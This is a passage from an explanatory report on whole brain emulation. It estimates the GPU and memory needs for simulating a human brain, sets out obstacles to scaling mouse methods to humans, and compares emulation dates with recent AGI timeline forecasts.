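The Fudan University simulation shows what computers can already do without a map of the brain's wiring. The team divided an MRI scan into cubes three millimetres wide, each of which would contain nearly two million neurons on average. They used one type of scan to set the number of neurons in each cube, and another, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to set the chance of a connection between any two cubes. They then generated the connections within and between cubes from probabilities, so the simulation could not reproduce the connections that store a particular memory.

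The model had 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The team adjusted it until its activity resembled brain scans of a person looking at pictures. Across the cortex, the correlation between simulated and real scans was 0.75, which shows that a model can match the scans without the right connections between cells.

The simulation ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) at 1/65 to 1/119 of natural speed, depending on how often the neurons fired. The longest run covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take around ten hours at the slowest speed. According to Schons, it was slow mainly because the processors spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

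An earlier simulation in Japan modelled the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, nearly 80% of the number in a whole human brain. It used 82,944 computing nodes and ran 578 times slower than a real brain. The team tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its main output neurons fired at rates within the range seen in animals.

### From 20,000 processors to 200,000

Schons estimates that running a human brain would take about 20,000 GPUs, compared with about 20 for a mouse, if each neuron is as simple as possible. The forum post starts with a more detailed model from the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. It divides each neuron into five compartments, so that different branches can behave differently, and allows each synapse to weaken or strengthen briefly after use. The model updates everything 10,000 times a second:

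neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million operations per second = 3.0 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 operations per second = 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The synapses account for 98% of the computation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind per second, so the model needs about 209,000 of these chips.

Even that many chips would be too few if the model updated every synapse at every step, because they would also have to read each synapse from memory 10,000 times a second. The post estimates that reading this data would take so long that the model would need 400,000 to a million chips.

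Most of these updates are unnecessary because neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second, and software can calculate in one step how a synapse has changed between spikes. An event-driven model therefore updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, this cuts the arithmetic for synapses about 800-fold.

After that, the limit is memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Simulating long-term learning would roughly double this, because each synapse needs extra numbers to track its recent history. Storing some numbers less precisely would bring the total down to about 3.5 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of around 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses could reduce this to between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still behave correctly without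 them.

| Assumptions | What sets the number | GPUs for a human brain at natural speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest neurons (Schons) | Memory and data transfer | 20,000 |
| Five-compartment neurons, constant updates | Arithmetic alone | 209,000 |
| The same, including time spent fetching data | Speed of memory | 400,000–1,000,000 |
| Five-compartment neurons, event-driven synapses, room for learning | Size of memory | 40,000 |
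| The same, without the weakest synapses | Size of memory | 10,000–20,000 |

The two 20,000 figures are for very different models, one with simple neurons and one with detailed neurons but several shortcuts.

The number of synapses in the whole human brain is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At the top of that range, the memory requirement would be nearly six times as high. A very detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Neither of the models above includes glial cells or the chemicals that drift between neurons.

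Even so, computing looks like a smaller obstacle than mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cluster of 100,000 chips at Elon Musk's company xAI, already several times as many as the lower estimates require. At $2 per chip per hour, running 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, which is too expensive for ordinary work but affordable for a scientific demonstration.

The harder problem is connecting the chips. A mouse model on 20 GPUs could fit in a few neighbouring machines, but a human model has to send spikes between thousands of processors, which must all finish one step before starting the next. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processors' arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory speed has increased 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. Forecasts based only on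 processing power, like the hardware dates in the 2008 roadmap, may therefore be too early for models that spend most of their time moving data.

Chips designed to work like neurons avoid some of this traffic because they compute only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but holding 170 trillion synapses would take more than 1,300.

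### What can't be scaled up from a mouse

Some of the best methods for mice can't be used directly on people. To preserve a mouse's brain, researchers pump chemicals through its blood vessels, which reach the tissue before it decays. With a human donor, they normally have to wait until after death, when the tissue has already begun to break down. Surgery provides fresher samples, such as the cubic millimetre of cortex, but only in small pieces and often from patients with a brain disorder.

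Barcodes are even harder to use in humans. Researchers would have to infect a living person's whole brain with a virus carrying the barcode genes so that they could map the brain later, which would be very hard to justify. Without barcodes, a human project would have to rely on software that recognises neurons by their shape.

Recording is limited for the same reasons. In one study, surgeons inserted electrodes into the brains of eight patients and recorded 596 neurons in total, at most about 100 at once, for 10 to 20 minutes at a time. Researchers can also test slices of living tissue left over from surgery, or human neurons grown in a dish. These tests would help show whether rules learned from mice apply to human cells, but not how a whole human brain behaves.

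Scanning destroys the brain, so a mistake could be very expensive. A team that realized after scanning a mouse that it should have stained another protein could prepare another mouse, but after a human scan it would need a new donor and perhaps another $100 billion. If it were emulating a particular person, there would be no second brain to scan. With electron microscopy, researchers can keep the slices and photograph some areas again, but VIPS dissolves the tissue as it goes. A cautious team would therefore map and emulate several mice, and perhaps monkeys, before attempting a human. Each of these steps would add time that can't be predicted from the difference in brain size.

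The ethical stakes are higher too. Researchers can switch off a mouse model that doesn't work and try again. A faulty human emulation might be confused or distressed, if emulations can have experiences. A review board might reasonably want evidence about this before anyone ran one. Donors would also have to consent to uses of their brains that nobody can yet describe in detail.

Of all the parts of the problem, the rules for learning depend least on brain size. One way to find them is to grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, and then preserve them to see what changed. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and preserving a neuron kills it, so each one shows the result at only one moment. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be enough, but the forum post estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

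Much of this would only need to be done once, since the same rules could apply to every neuron of a given type. But mouse rules might not be accurate enough for people. Drugs, hormones, lack of sleep and small genetic differences can all affect how a person learns, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out normal and gradually develop a different personality. Researchers could check a mouse emulation for such changes by training many genetically similar mice alongside it for their whole two-year lives. They could not compare an emulation of a particular person with the original, because they would have destroyed that person's brain to make it.

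## How emulation dates compare with AGI forecasts

Many of the people hurrying to build emulations want them before AGI, so that emulated people can help make AGI safe. Since 2023, some forecasters have moved their AGI dates several years earlier, while published dates for a human emulation have changed much less. AGI could also make emulation arrive sooner, so the two dates depend on each other.

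### What the AGI forecasts measure

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports forecasts for two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. "Full automation of labour" arrives when people could build machines that meet the same standard for every occupation. The combined forecast for this was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap between the 50% dates shows how much the wording affected the forecasts.

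A more recent survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

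The institute asked its panel when more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same condition. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century would move the experts' median to the late 2050s.

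The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AGI much sooner. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts two earlier milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

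The AI Futures Project expects AI to match top experts about 20 years before the expert panel expects it to match the 90th percentile, even though matching top experts is harder. The panel's cost limit and the need for a majority to agree might explain a few of those years. Most of the difference must come from disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

An early human emulation probably wouldn't count as AGI by the panel's definition, even if it arrived first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, estimates that an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run and would run at most about five times as fast as a living brain. An hour of the emulated person's work would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 that a senior professional costs and well above the panel's limit of five times.

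### The dates side by side

The table pairs each emulation estimate with AGI forecasts from about the same time. It uses medians where they exist and treats "late 2040s" as about 2048.

| Human emulation | AGI or a related AI milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Song's proposal, May 2023: 2028 | Dalrymple's assumption, May 2023: 2033 | Emulation 5 years earlier |
| Dalrymple's plan, May 2023: 2033 | Dalrymple's assumption, May 2023: 2033 | None, by design |
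| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, August–October 2024: 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) | Grace and colleagues, October 2023, machine intelligence: 2047 (10% by 2027) | AGI 78 years earlier |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, August–October 2024: 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) | Grace and colleagues, October 2023, full automation: 2116 (10% by 2037) | Full automation 9 years earlier |
| Metaculus, late 2025: 2073 (middle half 2042–2207) | Superforecasters, April–May 2026: 2047, if before 2100 | AGI 26 years earlier |
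| Schons, 2026: late 2040s (could slip to the late 2090s) | Expert panel, April–May 2026: 2050, if before 2100 (middle half 2039–2065) | Almost none |
| Schons, 2026: late 2040s (could slip to the late 2090s) | AI Futures Project, April 2026, automated coder: mid-2028 or mid-2030, depending on the forecaster | Automated coder 18–20 years earlier |
| Schons, 2026: late 2040s (could slip to the late 2090s) | AI Futures Project, November 2026, top-expert AI: 35–65% chance before 2028 | AGI about 20 years earlier |

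The two workshop rows show what people were planning for, and neither contains a forecast with probabilities. Anders Sandberg's talk at the same meeting left open whether emulation or AGI would come first, and its title included "Too Little, Too Late" as one of the possibilities, according to Foresight Institute.

The neuroscientists' forecast for emulation and the AI researchers' forecast are either 78 or 9 years apart, depending on which question the AI researchers were answering. Even with the 78-year gap, the forecasts overlap somewhat, because the neuroscientists gave a 10% chance of emulation by 2075 and the AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machine intelligence would arrive after 2047.

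The overlap is much larger for Schons and the expert panel. His optimistic date for emulation is two years before the panel's median for AGI, and his full range extends more than 30 years past the date by which the panel gave AGI a 75% chance. But this comparison makes emulation look earlier relative to AGI, because it sets an optimistic date against a median. In the Metaculus row, which compares two medians, AGI comes 26 years before emulation. Even so, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast contains most of the expert panel's.

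Schons's emulation forecast hardly overlaps with the AI Futures Project's AGI forecasts. Emulation would come first only if AI progress stalled for about two decades or Schons were far too pessimistic. The group doesn't rule out a long delay. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave a 20% chance that even the automated coder would not arrive by January 2035.

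### AGI dates moved most

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, three months after their previous forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert AI also moved earlier by about a year and a half. One reason was that the length of the software tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half.

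The forecasts changed little in August, then moved sharply in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up an under 4% chance of happening by November.

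All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods extend the same recent acceleration, and several rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and the low end would justify a much smaller change. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

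The expert panel's dates, however, may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated that progress most, but AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

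The median expert in the panel's survey expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours.

Underestimating progress over 18 months doesn't show that a forecast of 2050 is decades too late. Some forecasters who follow AI closely also doubt the earliest dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

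Changes in emulation dates are harder to track because nobody has repeated a survey of them. An older baseline is Anders Sandberg's statistical model of when emulation might arrive, described in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* gives his median date for the technology first becoming available as 2064. That is between Schons's late 2040s and Metaculus's 2073, so there is little sign that estimates have generally moved earlier or later, although Schons himself has become more optimistic since 2023.

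The reasons for the changing gap therefore vary between rows:

- For the 2023 workshop, both dates moved. On the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, AGI could arrive around 2028 instead of 2033, while Song's 2028 upload now looks out of reach.
- For the neuroscientists, only the AI date has an update, and the result depends on whom one asks. The expert panel's 2050 would shrink the 78-year gap to 75 years. The AI Futures Project's date would widen it to about 97.
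- For Schons, the gap with the AI Futures Project widened because AGI dates moved. His own date stayed the same.

A change of one or two years barely alters a 20-year gap, but it greatly affects what anyone could do before AGI. Someone who accepted Lifland's forecast in April could still have planned a project lasting four years or more, but by November Lifland's forecast left little more than one year.

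### The argument that emulation will come second

The LessWrong memo's first argument is about timing. Its author accepts Schons's dates and expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10 (about 2031 to 2036). On those dates, human emulation would come at least a decade too late.

The emulation that Schons forecasts a date for would also be less useful than the one safety researchers want. It would not be a copy of a person whom others already trust and, on the author's reading, it couldn't learn. An emulated researcher who could work on a problem for months would take even longer.

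The author also expects any lead AI has over emulation to last. AI has improved quickly and seems unlikely to stop at the level that makes emulation possible. Human brains evolved under physical limits that computers don't share, and much of the brain's activity is unrelated to abstract thought. By the time the first emulation is ready, AI systems should be able to do the same work better for much less money.

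The claim that emulation dates have "essentially no overlap" with AGI dates fits the author's own forecast and the AI Futures Project's, but not the expert panel's, so it is too strong. The author adds that everyone who has thought about the question seems to agree. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* reports that researchers do tend to think the first AGI won't come from emulation, but also that opinions differ.

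The order could also reverse if AI progress stalled. Carboncopies considers a scenario in which companies build computing clusters costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion and still don't have AGI. Scaling up further would probably not be cost-effective, because employing human researchers would be cheaper than creating artificial ones. AGI would then require new ideas, which would give emulation more time to catch up. This is a reasonable argument for continuing emulation research as a hedge, but AI progress sped up in 2026, which makes the scenario less likely.

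### Whether the order reflects funding

Supporters of emulation can reply that AGI is ahead because it has received far more funding. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and the memo puts spending at probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI receives hundreds of billions, or roughly 10,000 times as much. On this view, the dates reflect what investors and governments have chosen to fund, and are weak evidence of which problem is harder.

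The memo's author agrees that spending on the scale of AI would bring emulation substantially closer, but doubts that anyone will spend that much before AGI arrives.

Schons's budgets are one way to test the argument. They rise from about $100 million for a small animal to $1 billion for a mouse and tens of billions for a human. Spread over 20 years, the total would be a small fraction of what the world spends on AI. At $30 million a year, however, paying for the small animal and the mouse alone would take about 37 years, until the early 2060s. A shortage of money could therefore easily delay a human emulation until late in the century.

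Schons's late-2040s date already assumes that the money arrives. A lack of funding could delay emulation beyond that date, but it doesn't explain why a well-funded programme would still finish about 20 years after the AI Futures Project expects AGI. The programme would take that long because it would have to succeed with smaller brains first. Extra money would buy more microscopes, but the team still wouldn't know in advance which molecules matter.

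The most optimistic costed plan came from the 2024 Berkeley workshop, where one group thought a detailed human emulation would take ten years and cost $2–4 billion. If the group was right and the money had been provided immediately, the emulation would have been ready in 2034. That is well before the expert panel's median for AGI, but about six years after the AI Futures Project's latest date. So if AGI is still decades away, funding could have determined which came first. If AGI arrives around 2028, emulation would have to have been funded many years before 2024 to come first.

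### What a billion dollars could buy

A billion dollars is 10 to 50 times the memo's estimate of the field's annual spending. If progress rose in proportion to spending, that sum would produce a decade or more of progress at the current rate. A decade of progress would close only half of a 20-year gap.

The memo's author gives several reasons to expect less. A field this small can't hire and train people or build laboratories quickly enough to spend the money well, and the author expects basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. A mouse connectome might turn out to lack the molecular information that an emulation needs, and researchers couldn't tell until they understood how neurons work and learn. Finding the rules of learning would be the most valuable project but also the least likely to succeed in time, because almost nobody is working on it.

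The author therefore estimates how many months spending before AGI would cut from the wait for emulations after it. The estimates are guesses, but they are very small. If AGI is 20 years away, all the field's work until then would shorten the wait by about three months, and if it is three years away, by about two weeks. An extra $100 million would shorten it by about 0.3 months, and $1 billion by about half a month.

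Even a short delay could matter in one scenario, in which countries agree to halt AI development and emulations have to be ready before the agreement collapses. Suppose building the emulations takes T months, extra spending saves Δ months, and the agreement has a constant risk h of collapsing each month. The chance that the saving makes the difference is the chance that the agreement collapses between the earlier finishing date and the later one:

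benefit = e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT)

For small savings, the benefit is largest when h = 1/T, meaning that the agreement lasts on average as long as the work. If T is 12 months, as the memo assumes, saving 0.3 months gives a benefit of 0.9%, and saving half a month gives 1.6%. The author puts the chance of this scenario at only 1%, based on a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that countries could agree on a halt.

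The result depends heavily on the guess that earlier research would save so little time. The author assumes that advanced AI would replace most of that research. But part of the 12 months is spent waiting for living neurons to mature, which even a very capable AI could not speed up. If measuring how neurons learn ahead of time saved six months, the same formula would give a benefit of 24%.

At the memo's prices, $1 billion would pay for roughly ten million such measurements. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, or which measurements to take, so a six-month saving is far from certain. Still, the possibility suggests that a funder who expects AGI soon should prefer experiments on learning to a complete mouse map. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the money can't bring emulation before AGI, but it might shorten the wait afterwards by more than the memo's estimate.

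### If AGI comes first

According to the memo, emulation could come several years after AGI, but probably not just several months after. Even with superintelligent AI, the work would take at least six months and more likely over a year.

Most of the steps have to happen in order. Testing a mouse emulation, for example, means little until researchers have worked out at least roughly how neurons learn. Molecular simulations might replace many of the experiments on living neurons, but researchers would still need at least one batch of real cells to check the results. Checking that an emulation behaves normally over long periods would also take time.

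The equipment could add to the delay. By the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in three months would need about 64,000 microscopes of a kind nobody has built. Factories would have to make them while the AI was still learning which molecules the microscopes needed to detect. If the mouse tests showed the design was wrong, much of the equipment might need changing. A year therefore looks like an optimistic minimum.

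Schons doubts that AI can speed up the laboratory work this much, but some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. The memo assumes a superintelligence with about $10 billion of equipment running in parallel, whereas Schons discusses AI progress in a field where skills are scarce and instruments are expensive. If AGI arrived but had access to too few laboratories, his view would be the better guide.

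Someone who expects top-expert AI around 2028 and accepts the memo's schedule should therefore expect a human emulation in the early 2030s, well before Schons's date. AGI would still come first, but by a few years instead of 20. The 20-year gap makes sense only if AGI is close and will do little to speed up neuroscience.

The same reasoning applies to the overlaps in the table. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a human emulation by January 2042. If many of them were counting on AGI to develop emulation, their early dates depend on AGI arriving first and are not evidence that emulation might precede it.
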